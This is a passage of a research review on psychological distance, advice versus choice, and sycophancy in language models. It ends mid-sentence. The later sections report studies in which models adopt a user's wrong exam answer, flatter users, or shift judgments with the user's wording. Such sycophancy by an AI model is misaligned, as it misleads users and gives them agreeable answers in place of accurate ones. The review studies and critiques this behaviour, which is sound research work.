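In the experiment on 355 people's conflicts, by contrast, distanced writing did not reduce negative feelings any more than writing with "I" did. It increased positive feelings, mainly serenity, by 0.23 on a six-point scale, while first-person writing left them almost unchanged. People who used the third person also came to see the conflict as somewhat more advantageous to them. Their views of who was responsible, how important the conflict was and how well they could cope changed no more than in the other group. The absence of the expected drop in negative feelings matters because much of the research on wise reasoning concerns the same sort of quarrel.

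Physical pain seems to respond little, if at all, to third-person self-talk. Gunnarsson and Agerström (2024), in *Pain From a Distance*, asked 292 students and staff at a Swedish university to keep a hand in water at 1°C for as long as they could, up to five minutes. Some read sentences that used their own name, as in "Helena's pain", and others read the same sentences with "my pain" or "the pain". A fourth group read nothing. The third-person group did not tolerate the cold significantly longer than any other group or report significantly less pain or distress, though the study could not rule out a small effect. Reading prepared sentences about the nervous system is also very different from reflecting on one's own troubles, so the result tells us more about the limits of changing the pronoun than about distanced reflection.

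### From calmer feelings to wiser reasoning

A reliable calming effect would still not show that calm makes people wiser. In Kross and Grossmann's experiments on jobs and elections, distance made people reason more wisely without making them feel any better. Wise reasoning may even change emotions, rather than the reverse. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that growth in wise reasoning helped their diary writers feel a broader and more even mix of negative emotions, instead of one dominant emotion.

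Their diary experiments are the best evidence on the last steps of the chain and the main evidence on whether the benefit continues after people stop following an instruction.

### A diary in the third person

The first experiment followed 149 people in Canada, most of them students, through four weeks of diary writing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write about themselves in the first or third person. Each day, participants indicated which social events they had experienced from a list that included arguments and celebrations. If there were several, a computer program chose one, giving unpleasant events priority. Participants then described the event and their thoughts about it. They skipped the exercise on days without a suitable event, so they completed only about nine reflections on average.

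Besides changing pronouns, the third-person group had to picture the event from an outside perspective before writing and ask themselves "Why is he/she feeling or behaving this way?" This made the diary closer to the combined visual and verbal methods that performed best in the meta-analysis of 48 studies, so we can't tell from it how much changing pronouns alone would achieve.

Participants visited a laboratory about a week before the diary and again a week after it. On each visit, they recalled a recent conflict or irritating encounter, thought about it for at least 30 seconds and wrote at least a paragraph about it. The raters scored each of the five themes of wise reasoning from 1 (absent) to 5 (raised several times and explored in depth at least twice). Most scores were near the bottom of the scale.

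The second experiment ran online for a week with 406 American and Canadian adults. It added a third group that received no instruction about pronouns. The follow-up survey came one day after the diary. The table shows how much each group's wise reasoning grew, in points on the five-point scale, adjusted for the many low scores. The r values express the same growth as a correlation, where 0 means no change.

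| Diary | Wording | Growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Third person | 0.13 | .117 |
| One month | First person | 0.02 | .019 |
| One week | Third person | 0.31 | .186 |
| One week | First person | 0.16 | .102 |
| One week | No instruction | 0.13 | .089 |

In both experiments the third-person group improved significantly more than the others. The no-instruction group is a check on whether being told to write "I" made people's reflections artificially self-absorbed. It apparently didn't, since the two comparison groups finished at about the same level (p = .805).

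The advantage is small. In the month-long experiment, the difference in growth between the two groups corresponds to an r of .084, so it explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. Grossmann and colleagues call the training effects small to moderate, with r values up to .267, but the highest values describe change within the third-person group, and the comparison groups changed too. In the week-long experiment, consideration of other people's perspectives grew by .266 in the third-person group and by about .21 in each of the others.

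The month-long result has further weaknesses. After the diary, the third-person group did not score significantly higher than the first-person group (p = .320). The groups differed in how much they had changed. The reported figures imply that the third-person group started slightly lower and finished slightly higher, though neither gap was significant. A group that starts low by chance will tend to drift back towards the average without any training, so this may explain some of the growth. People were also more likely to leave the third-person group. Of the 77 people assigned to it, 57 attended the final session, compared with 63 of the 72 assigned to the first-person group. The statistical model allowed for missing data, but no model can fully correct for it if the people who left were those who disliked or struggled with the exercise.

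The week-long experiment is more convincing on this point. After the diary, the third-person group scored higher than each comparison group (p = .045 for both, r = .080), and few people dropped out of any group.

In the month-long experiment, the difference in growth remained when the researchers controlled for the kind of conflict, who was involved and where it took place. It also remained when they controlled for how much people wrote, how many bad experiences people had during the month, their age and their score on a reasoning test. In both experiments, the improvement was clearest for intellectual humility, considering other people's perspectives and searching for a resolution. After the month-long diary, people were no more likely than before to expect circumstances to change or to look for a compromise.

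### Whether attention widens

Grossmann and colleagues measured how broadly people were thinking by counting pronouns in the laboratory accounts. They treated "we" and "us" as signs of broad focus, and "I" and "me" as signs of narrow focus. The proportion of broad references rose by 0.05 in the third-person group and hardly changed in the first-person group.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one change goes together with another. If a is the change in self-focus and b is the difference in wise reasoning associated with each unit of self-focus, then

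indirect effect = a × b.

Here a was 0.05 and b was 0.41, so the indirect effect was about 0.02 points. The third-person group's total growth was about 0.13 points. Broader self-focus accounted for 13.77% of that growth (calculated from unrounded figures), so most of it is unexplained even if we accept the causal explanation.

There are good reasons not to accept it yet. The researchers randomly assigned the diary wording but not the breadth of anyone's attention, so b is only a correlation. They also estimated the indirect effect within the third-person group alone, by comparing its accounts before and after the diary, so the estimate has no control group. And both measures came from the same paragraphs, so someone who writes "we should talk this over" uses a broad pronoun and also earns credit for seeking a resolution. When the researchers analysed the five themes separately, the search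 for a resolution was the one that drove the indirect effect. The link may therefore partly reflect the wording people use when they propose a resolution.

Evidence from another task goes against the idea that distance generally widens attention. In one of the experiments on dividing money with a stranger, Gainsburg and colleagues asked people to write about their decision before making it. Those who used the third person wrote less about the other person and moral principles such as fairness, but no less about themselves. Distance may help people concentrate on whatever the situation seems to call for, perhaps the relationship in a quarrel and the money in an anonymous game. This is speculation, but it fits both results better than the idea that distance always draws attention to other people.

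### Wiser reasoning without the third person

The most interesting result for training better judgment concerns transfer, meaning an improvement that carries over from practice to a new situation. On the seventh day of each diary week in the month-long experiment, participants wrote without any instruction about pronouns. In the third-person group, 16% of references to oneself were in the third person, compared with 6% in the first-person group. The habit carried over a little, but even during training, people in the third-person group mostly went back to "I" when they could.

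A week after the diary ended, nobody in either group used the third person in the laboratory accounts, yet the accounts by people who had practised it contained more wise reasoning than before. Distanced self-talk might improve people's reasoning only while they use it, or practice might teach them to consider things they previously missed, such as the other person's side, so that they eventually no longer need the wording. The month-long experiment supports the second possibility. A comparable test for a language model would be to train it on third-person prompts, then give it a first-person prompt with no reminder to take an outside view.

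However, the absence of third-person wording is less informative than it seems. Before writing, participants had to reconstruct the event using a standard method that told them to recall it from a first-person perspective, so anyone who then switched to the third person would have seemed to be ignoring the instructions. Participants might also have used their own names silently, but the researchers could examine only what they wrote.

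In the week-long experiment, the third-person group clearly outscored the others after training, but some of the third-person wording carried over unprompted into the follow-up survey. The group may have reasoned better because its members were still using the technique. The wording disappeared only in the month-long experiment, where the groups did not differ significantly after training. The best evidence that the diary works therefore comes from a different experiment than the best evidence that its benefit outlasts the wording.

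It is also unclear how new the later conflicts were. In the month-long experiment, a week had passed since the last diary entry, so many people probably had a new quarrel or irritation to describe. In the week-long experiment, only a day had passed, so some people may have chosen an event they had already written about in the third person.

Neither experiment measured wise reasoning more than a week after practice ended. In the month-long experiment, a survey a month later found that people in the third-person group felt more positively towards those close to them during conflicts, but these warmer feelings don't show that they reasoned more wisely about the conflicts. Grossmann and colleagues note that the training covered only conflicts between individuals, and they leave open whether it would help with politics, financial decisions or disputes between groups. They also say the findings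 need independent replication before anyone can be confident in them.

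## Giving advice and making the decision

The experiments on Solomon's paradox and the diary studies scored how people reasoned, while research on advice looks at what people decide. Typically, researchers give everyone the same dilemma but ask some people what they would do and others what they would tell someone else to do. The two groups often give different answers because they weigh the facts differently, but it is much less clear that the advisers' answers are better.

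### One attribute or several

Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice*, proposed that people weigh the attributes of their options fairly evenly when they choose for themselves, but concentrate on the most important attribute when they advise someone else. For example, if Nadia and her adviser both score each attribute of her two job offers out of ten, Nadia would weigh the scores fairly evenly, while her adviser would focus on the scores for the most important attribute.

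| Job | Pay | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 8 |

If w is the weight a person gives to interest, and pay gets the rest, then

value = w × interest + (1 − w) × pay.

Nadia gives the two attributes equal weight (w = 0.5), so job A is worth 7 and job B is worth 6. Her adviser thinks interesting work matters most and sets w at 0.8, which makes job A worth 5.8 and job B worth 7.2. They agree on every fact about the jobs but prefer different jobs, because the preference switches from A to B when w rises above 0.625. At the extreme, an adviser may follow a lexicographic rule, choosing the option that is best on the most important attribute and using the others only to break ties. An adviser who applies that rule here always picks job B, because its work is more interesting.

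Neither weighting is a mistake in itself. If Nadia has large debts, her adviser is probably giving pay too little weight. If she has already left two well-paid jobs out of boredom, she may be giving it too much.

Kray and Gonzalez tested their proposal in three studies. In the first, 138 people considered two hypothetical jobs that differed on two attributes, and either chose for themselves or advised a best friend or an acquaintance. People advising an acquaintance favored the job that was better on the more important attribute more often than people choosing for themselves did. The second study, with 62 people, set an option that was good on two attributes against one good on a single, socially important attribute, and the results again fitted the proposal. The third used a real budget cut that would force some university students to change their major. Among 170 participants, those advising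 a student in another department favored staying with the current major significantly more often than those deciding for themselves.

Gonzalez suggests that this is why another person's choice can seem simple when one's own seems hard. According to Polman and Vohs (2016), Kray reported in a later study (2000) that people see fewer trade-offs when they decide for others. An adviser's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the advice is good, because a decision also feels easy to someone who has overlooked much of what makes it difficult.

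### Idealistic advice

*Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012) reports six studies of which attributes advisers favour, using dilemmas that set principles or personal fulfilment against practical concerns. In the first, 115 students considered two possible partners for a university assignment. Ben usually finished his work on time but did not always make people comfortable expressing their opinions, while Adam had the opposite strengths. Adam counted as the idealistic option. The table shows how often people advised or chose the idealistic option in this study and three others.

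| Dilemma | Advised it | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Partner for an assignment (Study 1) | 76% | 52.4% |
| Medical school or a well-paid job (Study 3) | 69.4% | 42.8% |
| Unpaid help with a student's research (Study 5) | 100% | 36% |
| A real dilemma from memory (Study 6) | 51.4% | 34.8% |

In the first study, advisers also rated a good atmosphere as more important than choosers did (7.66 against 6.83 out of ten) and punctuality as less important (6.90 against 7.42). As in the example of Nadia's job offers, the advisers weighted the two attributes differently from choosers but ignored neither.

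In another experiment, 130 students listed reasons for and against volunteering for a charity before answering. Advisers listed more reasons in favour than choosers did (an average of 3.11 versus 2.60) but about as many against (2.34 versus 2.27), which suggests that advisers don't simply overlook the drawbacks.

In Study 4, 81 students advised Ben, a biology graduate who had to decide between medical school and a well-paid job. Before advising him, they closed their eyes for a minute and imagined either what they would advise or what they would do in his place. Of those who imagined giving advice, 75% recommended medical school, compared with 54% of those who imagined choosing. Study 4 didn't include choosers, but 42.8% of the choosers in Study 3 picked medical school. The gap between advisers and those choosers was about 32 percentage points for students who imagined advising and about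 11 for students who imagined choosing. Danziger and colleagues conclude that advisers don't normally ask themselves what they would do.

The result for Study 4 is only just significant (p = .045), as are several others in the article, including the one for dilemmas from memory (p = .05). The individual percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern is more credible because it appeared in several dilemmas.

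The largest gap, in Study 5, has a simple explanation that has little to do with perspective. Participants played an online guessing game with a student who was secretly working for the researchers. During the game, she asked some participants whether they would volunteer for a doctoral student's experiments and others whether she should. All the advisers told her to volunteer, which required nothing of them, while choosers who volunteered had to give up an evening. (The reported test statistic suggests that the 100% and 36% cover only people whom she asked about the following week.) When the request was for an experiment three months away that would probably not need them, choosers offered about 27 minutes on average, compared with about 6 minutes for the following week. Danziger and colleagues attribute this to greater psychological distance, but these choosers were also less likely to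 have to give up the time they offered.

Human advisers also respond to what the other person wants to hear. In a second version of the assignment dilemma, the researchers told advisers which partner the student preferred. When the student preferred Adam, 70% of advisers recommended him, compared with 50% when the student preferred Ben. This resembles sycophancy, though a student's preference is also a legitimate reason to recommend a partner. Advisers who disagreed with the student's preference urged the student much more strongly to think carefully about the other partner (8.97 out of ten) than advisers who agreed with it (5.37).

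### Risks taken on someone else's behalf

If distance made people more rational in general, we might expect a consistent difference between the risks they take for themselves and those they take for others. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, looked for one in 78 effect sizes from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They excluded studies of advice and included only those in which people decided for someone who had no say, so their results bear on the effects of distance but don't directly test advice. In the table, positive numbers mean that people took more risk for others than for themselves.

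| Kind of decision | Number of effects | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relationships | 9 | 0.554 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.267 |
| Financial, all | 54 | 0.010 |
| Financial, gains only | 24 | 0.163 |
| Financial, losses only | 12 | −0.264 |

The overall average effect was 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.092 to 0.109, but it combines effects in opposite directions. People were bolder for a friend who might ask someone on a date than for themselves, and more cautious for a patient who needed treatment. With money, they took less risk for others when the choice was between losses, and perhaps slightly more when it was between gains (p = .054).

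The estimate for relationships is less general than it looks, because all of those studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios. Nearly all the financial studies involved small sums, so they provide little evidence about how someone would manage another person's pension.

A second meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also found a small average difference (d = 0.10), according to *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025). But the meta-analysis found much larger differences, from −0.66 to −0.78, in studies using hypothetical high-stakes decisions.

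Mayiwar looked for such differences among people who make decisions at work. He ran four preregistered experiments with 1,337 Norwegian participants. Financial advisers considered a pension investment, leaders in local government and at a hospital considered layoffs, and a general sample of employees and leaders considered a salary negotiation. Each person decided either for themselves or for somebody else, a client in the first experiment and a colleague in the others.

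Everyone chose between a safe option and a risky one twice, once with the outcomes worded as gains and once with the same outcomes worded as losses. For example, a plan that saves 200 of 600 jobs is the same as one that loses 400 of them. People usually take more risks when the outcomes are worded as losses. The table gives the average preference for the risky option on a nine-point scale.

| Participants | For oneself | For another | Gain wording | Loss wording |
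|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers | 3.45 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| 237 local government staff | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 239 hospital staff | 4.28 | 4.27 | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| 590 employees and leaders | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.28 | 3.61 |

None of the differences between deciding for oneself and for another person was significant. The wording significantly affected decisions in all four experiments, and Mayiwar found no sign that it affected decisions for others less. Deciding for someone else therefore didn't stop this kind of framing from influencing these people's judgment. But some psychologists argue that responding to the wording isn't always irrational, because a speaker's choice of words can convey information about the situation.

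The financial advisers were the exception. They reported relying less on intuition for clients than for themselves (5.01 against 5.74 on a nine-point scale), and they took fewer risks for clients in an exploratory analysis of their yes-or-no choices. Mayiwar suggests that this might be because their training emphasises careful decisions on behalf of clients. Another possible reason is that the other groups were deciding for colleagues rather than clients.

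These experiments are evidence against large differences but not small ones. The smallest gap each had a good chance of detecting was between 0.25 and 0.39 standard deviations, depending on its sample size, so they could easily have missed the 0.10 gap from the meta-analysis. They were also better suited to detecting a complete reversal of the wording effect than a partial reduction.

### Why advisers and choosers differ

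Danziger and colleagues explain their results by construal level theory. On their account, an adviser is more psychologically distant from the dilemma and so thinks more about why someone would act than how. In Study 3, they first asked some advisers questions about how to stay healthy, to put them in a practical frame of mind. Only 45% of this group then recommended medical school, close to the 42.8% of choosers who picked it. But Calderon and colleagues and *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* found that the general theory did badly in large replications. Asking people to think about practical steps may well make their advice more practical, but this doesn't show that distance is what normally makes advice idealistic.

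Emotion may also help explain why people advise others differently than they choose for themselves. Someone who advises a friend to ask a colleague on a date doesn't feel the friend's fear of rejection. In a study of such scenarios that Danziger and colleagues describe, anxiety and threats to self-esteem helped to explain what people chose for themselves but not what they advised. If emotion does explain the difference, people should also be less cautious about gains and less reckless about losses when the money belongs to someone else, which roughly matches the financial results in the meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues. But when Mayiwar pooled his four experiments, people deciding for others reported feeling slightly calmer and still took about the same risks.

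Dana and Cain (2015), in *Advice versus choice*, emphasise that people tend to blame an adviser for a loss more than they credit one for a gain. An adviser who wants to keep a good relationship therefore has a reason to recommend caution. Dana and Cain cite a survey in which female gynaecologists and obstetricians advised patients to have mammograms earlier and more often than they had them themselves. These doctors may fear liability, but they may instead be giving good advice that they neglect to follow. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment that provides more direct evidence. People took more risk with someone else's money than with their own, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters made them accountable for the decision.

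Blame is a problematic explanation because it can support opposite predictions. Dana and Cain expect people to be especially cautious about causing losses to others. *Self other differences in decision making under risk* starts from the hypothesis that people will gamble more for others to avoid a sure loss, since they would be responsible for it. The same paper also reports two studies in which people were more cautious about gains when they chose for others. The meta-analysis leans the other way for financial gains, and its results for losses fit Dana and Cain's version better.

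Social norms most easily explain the differences between domains. On this view, people recommend whatever their society approves of. Many people admire taking a chance on romance, but few admire taking a chance with a friend's health. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* gives the example of a passenger who could sit next to someone who is ill or ask for another seat. A person might sit there without much thought but hesitate to recommend that a friend do the same.

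Zou and Savani (2019), in *Descriptive norms for me, injunctive norms for you*, tested a more precise version of this idea. They asked Americans about 30 risky activities. Some participants rated how likely their peers were to do each one, and others rated whether their peers would think people should do it. Everyone then rated either how likely they were to do the activity themselves or how likely they were to encourage a loved one to do it. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings for each of the 409 people in the analysis, and the table gives the averages.

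| Decision | What peers do | What peers approve of |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it oneself | .67 | .63 |
| Encouraging a loved one | .59 | .72 |

Approval predicted people's recommendations significantly better than their own behaviour, while peers' behaviour better predicted what people would do themselves. All four correlations are high, however, so the difference is one of degree. The study is also correlational, and people may assume that their peers share their views, so someone who already wants to encourage an activity might report that others approve of it.

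These explanations can all be partly true, and most of the experiments weren't designed to separate them. Norms seem to best explain why people are bolder when choosing for others in romance and more cautious in medicine, though blame probably adds to the caution. Construal level currently has the weakest support.

### Whether the outsider decides better

Almost none of these dilemmas has a correct answer. A student may get the assignment in on time by picking Ben but enjoy it more by picking Adam. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether the advice or the choice worked out better. Zou and Savani conclude that, at least for risk, recommendations aren't necessarily better or worse than people's own decisions, because different norms influence the two. They note that much of the literature has treated recommendations as more rational.

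Danziger and colleagues describe a study that compared how women and male experts judged ways to reduce the risk of sexual assault. Both groups considered safety equally important, but the women, who would have to live with the precautions, were more sensitive to their daily burden, such as restrictions on where they could go. An outsider's more distant view gives more weight to safety, but it isn't more accurate if it discounts a real loss of freedom.

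Dana and Cain recommend reducing the distance in some cases. They suggest asking an adviser "What would you do?" instead of "What should I do?", so that the adviser feels less accountable. They also suggest that advisers who know little about a person's tastes recommend what they would choose themselves. The students in Study 4 did something similar when they imagined being in Ben's place, and this moved their advice towards the practical option.

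But the same article recommends an outside view to patients who are reluctant to seek a second opinion, perhaps because they don't want to offend their doctor. Asking what they would tell someone else to do can help them set that worry aside, and Dana and Cain cite evidence that this leads to better treatment. The worry should have little influence on a medical decision. But distance may also lead a biology graduate who can't afford seven years of medical school to overlook that constraint, which should count heavily. Whether distance helps therefore depends on how much the considerations it plays down should matter to the decision.

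This also limits what we can conclude from Solomon's paradox. Someone who reasons wisely about a friend's quarrel may still recommend something the friend has good reason to reject.

The same caution applies when a language model favours Nadia when she is the user but Owen when both are strangers. The difference shows that the framing affected the model's judgment, but not which verdict is right. A developer who uses the strangers' version as the reference prompt trains the model to give that version's answer in both cases, which assumes that the outsider's answer is better. The research on human advice doesn't justify that assumption in general.

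## How models respond to "I believe" and "they believe"

The effects of framing are easier to judge on exam questions than on most dilemmas about careers and quarrels, because exam questions have correct answers. Researchers can give a language model a question, add a sentence in which someone supports a wrong answer, and vary who that person is. Models are usually more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the user believes it than when an ordinary third party does, but the difference is moderate, and several other features of a prompt matter more.

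### Seven models and a wrong answer

*When Truth Is Overridden* used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The experimenters put a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each question and counted how often the model chose that answer. The seven models were fairly small, with about seven billion parameters each. On average, they chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time.

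To compare the first and third person, the experimenters also described the person holding the opinion as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. In the first-person version, the user claimed to be, say, a professor of computer science and wrote "I believe". In the third-person version, the prompt described such a professor and continued with "they believe". The table shows how often each model agreed with an expert's wrong answer.

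| Model | "I believe" | "They believe" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.1% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 35.3% | 10.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 58.5% | 47.9% | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9% | 45.5% | 16.5 |
| OLMoE | 77.8% | 60.6% | 17.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 88.1% | 70.6% | 17.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 64.3% | 42.7% | 21.6 |
| Average | 62.3% | 48.1% | 14.2 |

The article reports an average increase of 13.6% for the first person. This must mean percentage points, because the relative increase in the table is about 29%. Even so, it doesn't quite match the detailed results, where the average gap is 14.2 points for experts, 14.6 for intermediates and 19.3 for beginners.

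Using the third person improved accuracy by less than these gaps suggest. With experts' opinions, average accuracy rose about 6 points, from 23.6% to 29.8%, while agreement with the wrong opinion fell by 14 points. The rest of the change was a shift to other wrong answers.

Users' claims about their own expertise made little difference to average agreement, which was 62.8% for self-described beginners and 62.3% for self-described experts. The article concludes that the models don't register expertise, but its third-person results suggest they do to some extent. Llama agreed with 23.9% of the wrong answers from third-person beginners and 35.3% of those from third-person experts, and Qwen showed a similar rise.

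Falcon, OPT and Pythia, pretrained models with no preference training, also followed "I believe" more often, so preference training can't be the only source of the gap. But all three scored below 20% even with third-person opinions, which is worse than guessing among four options. They may have been copying whichever letter the prompt mentioned, and doing so more readily after "I".

Replacing "I" with "they" also changed both the pronoun and the owner of the opinion, and a model might respond to either.

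### Where the wordings diverge inside a model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers, each of which updates the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of which answer the model would favour if processing stopped there.

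The experimenters first compared questions with and without a user's wrong opinion. In Llama's early layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. Between about layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it contained one.

They then measured how far first- and third-person opinions each moved the model away from its response to the plain question. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

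D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where P and Q are the probabilities that a layer gives to each possible output x under the two prompts. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. In Llama, both wordings stayed close to the plain question until about layer 24. After that the first-person prompts diverged faster, and they ended further away in the final layer.

This comparison shows that the difference appears late in processing, but it does little to explain the cause. At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's output, so a wording that changes more answers will tend to produce a larger divergence there, whatever the reason. The experimenters also found that the internal states formed separate groups for "I" and "they", which is unsurprising because the prompts contain different words. A model can represent that difference without using it to choose an answer.

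Activation patching is a better test of cause. Researchers copy the internal state from one prompt into the processing of another and see whether the answer changes. When they copied states from plain questions into prompts with a user's opinion, Llama's sycophancy fell by 36%. Copying in the other direction induced sycophancy. But they swapped states only between prompts with and without an opinion, not between "I believe" and "they believe" prompts. For Llama, they also swapped the state at layer 32, the last layer, where replacing the state is close to replacing the answer.

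*When Truth Is Overridden* suggests that "they" creates psychological distance, which reduces the pressure to conform. The internal measurements don't test that idea, because they would look much the same if the model had merely learned from its training text that people who address it directly deserve more weight.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, intervened more selectively by setting 1,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's billions of parameters to zero. They used examples of sycophancy to find parameters that seemed to support it, and did the same in Qwen2.5 7B. Sycophancy fell, and the models performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and software tools, even when those sources were right.

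The researchers then repeated the search using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the parameters they found had also appeared in the first search. Deference to users therefore seems to rely on some of the same parameters as the ordinary use of new information. This is causal evidence about sycophancy in general, but it doesn't explain why "I believe" has more influence than "they believe".

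### Questions, statements and whose belief it is

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) varied how prompts referred to the person holding a belief without changing who that person was. The researchers, most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, none with a clear right answer. They turned each question into ten prompts that affirmed or denied the same claim as a plain statement, a belief or a conviction. They attributed the beliefs and convictions either to "I" or to "the user".

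This produced 440 prompts, which they gave ten times each to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded all the responses from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a maximum score of 15.

The researchers estimated the effect of each wording with the model

η = α + β(wording) + β(topic) + β(model) + β(grader),

where a higher η makes a higher sycophancy score more likely. They also adjusted for the length of the response. If two wordings differ by d in their β values, the odds of a higher score differ by a factor of e^d.

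| Wording | Example | β |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta? | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. | −0.14 |
| Belief | I believe (or the user believes) that it is. | 0.72 |
| Conviction | I am (or the user is) convinced that it is. | 0.82 |
| First person | I believe, or I am convinced, that it is. | 0.88 |
| Third person | The user believes, or is convinced, that it is. | 0.66 |

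The difference between the first and third person is 0.22, which raises the odds of a higher score by about 25%. Everything other than questions averaged 0.59, which is 3.52 higher than questions. This difference is 16 times as large as the one between the first and third person, and it multiplies the odds by about 34. Responses to questions showed almost no sycophancy.

Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers measured sycophancy. A plain question contains no opinion for the model to endorse, so a response to it can hardly show excessive agreement. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Dubois and colleagues put it at 24 percentage points, which would be 3.6 points on the 15-point grading scale, but the median score was only 1. The two graders also differed in how sycophantic they rated responses, by 1.44 on the scale in the table. This difference is far larger than the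 effect of person, although the statistical model adjusted for the graders' disagreement.

The researchers interpret the rise from statements to beliefs to convictions as an effect of the user's certainty. That fits the small step from belief to conviction, but it fits the larger step from statement to belief less well, because in everyday English "I believe it's raining" is usually less certain than "It's raining". Another possible explanation is that "I believe" and "the user believes" both explicitly mark the claim as somebody's opinion. On this reading, attributing the claim to someone matters about four times as much as whether the prompt calls that person "I" or "the user" (0.86 against 0.22).

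In this study, the belief was the user's in both the first-person and third-person wording, and the effect was small. The gap in *When Truth Is Overridden* looks larger, and there the third-person belief was someone else's. Perhaps models respond more to who holds an opinion than to the pronoun. This inference is tentative because the two studies used different models, tasks and scores.

### Turning statements into questions

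Dubois and colleagues then tested whether having a model turn statements into questions would reduce sycophancy. In the one-step version, the model restated the user's claim as a question without pronouns and answered it. For instance, it would turn "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" into a question about whether such couples do. In the two-step version, one model wrote the question and passed it to another to answer. The table compares the results. Its values come from a separate analysis and can be compared only with one another.

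| Treatment of the user's claim | β |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Same model turns it into a question | 0.16 |
| Another model turns it into a question | −0.55 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The two-step version probably worked best because the answering model never received the user's original claim, which was still in the prompt in the one-step version. Changing "I" to "the user" instead had only a small effect.

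The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, recommends that users ask whether something is true instead of stating that they believe it. This advice is easy to follow and probably good for someone who wants a balanced answer. But a question can still lean one way, and some of the rewritten questions kept the user's negative wording, as in "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?"

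Rewriting can also remove information needed for a good answer. A user who is convinced that he should stop taking a prescribed medicine may be about to stop, and a general question about the medicine leaves that out. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, especially on medical subjects, and they did not test whether it keeps factual answers accurate. They also tested only impersonal claims, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when users describe their own quarrels.

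### How much ownership matters beside other cues

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested a much wider range of wordings in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They gave 14 models about 42,600 short-answer factual questions, first alone and then with a correct or incorrect opinion. They worded each opinion in 21 ways, covering eight dimensions: the user's expertise, the user's confidence, the outside source, the relative authority of user and model, social pressure, shared ownership, the stakes, and whether the consequences were reversible.

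The most influential wording presented the opinion as partly the model's own: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When the opinion was incorrect, this wording lowered average accuracy to 28%, which was 29 points below the result for the question alone. Attributing the opinion to an unnamed expert was the next most harmful wording and lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than plain "I think" did.

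The final question asks what "we" think just after the prompt has said what "we" think, so repeating the opinion is a natural way to continue the text and doesn't establish that models give special weight to opinions they share. Seo and colleagues raise this problem, and they also tested a version that began with "We think" but ended by asking what "you" think. The expert's opinion had the second-largest effect overall, so that version can't have caused a drop of more than 16 points. Much of the larger drop in the version that ended by asking what "we" think must therefore come from the closing question.

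Confidence mattered too, and "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive wording for both correct and incorrect opinions. Claims of expertise, claims of authority over the model and social pressure had little effect, with accuracy varying by at most two points within each. The user's claimed expertise also had little influence in the first-person results in *When Truth Is Overridden*.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, looked at how stable a model's judgments are when the user's manner changes. They gave nine models the same situations in eight versions. One was neutral, and others made the user sound confident, hesitant, upset or in need of reassurance. If a model gives a sycophantic response to m of the eight versions, its sensitivity score for that situation is

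m(8 − m) / 28,

which is the share of all pairs of versions that received different labels. The score is zero if every response is sycophantic or none is, and it peaks at 0.57 when the responses split evenly. On a set of doubtful personal statements, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234. That is close to the 0.25 a model would get if one version in eight always changed its judgment.

In a check on some of these statements, asking for reassurance raised the share of responses that agreed with the user by 22 percentage points. Saying that the user was upset made almost no difference (−0.8 points), although it had a small effect on moral verdicts. Huang and colleagues did not compare the user's opinion with anybody else's, so we can't use their results to rank the effect of ownership against these other effects. Their results show that a model's judgment can shift considerably even when the opinion remains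 the user's.

A model's answer can depend more on when a belief is stated than on whose belief it is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 model versions from different stages of training. When the original prompt included "I think the answer is X", models that had been through later training adopted the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of questions they had otherwise answered correctly. They did so on 61% to 100% when the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered.

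These rates combine two things, how strongly an opinion moves the model and how firmly the model held its first answer. Yao and colleagues separated them by defining

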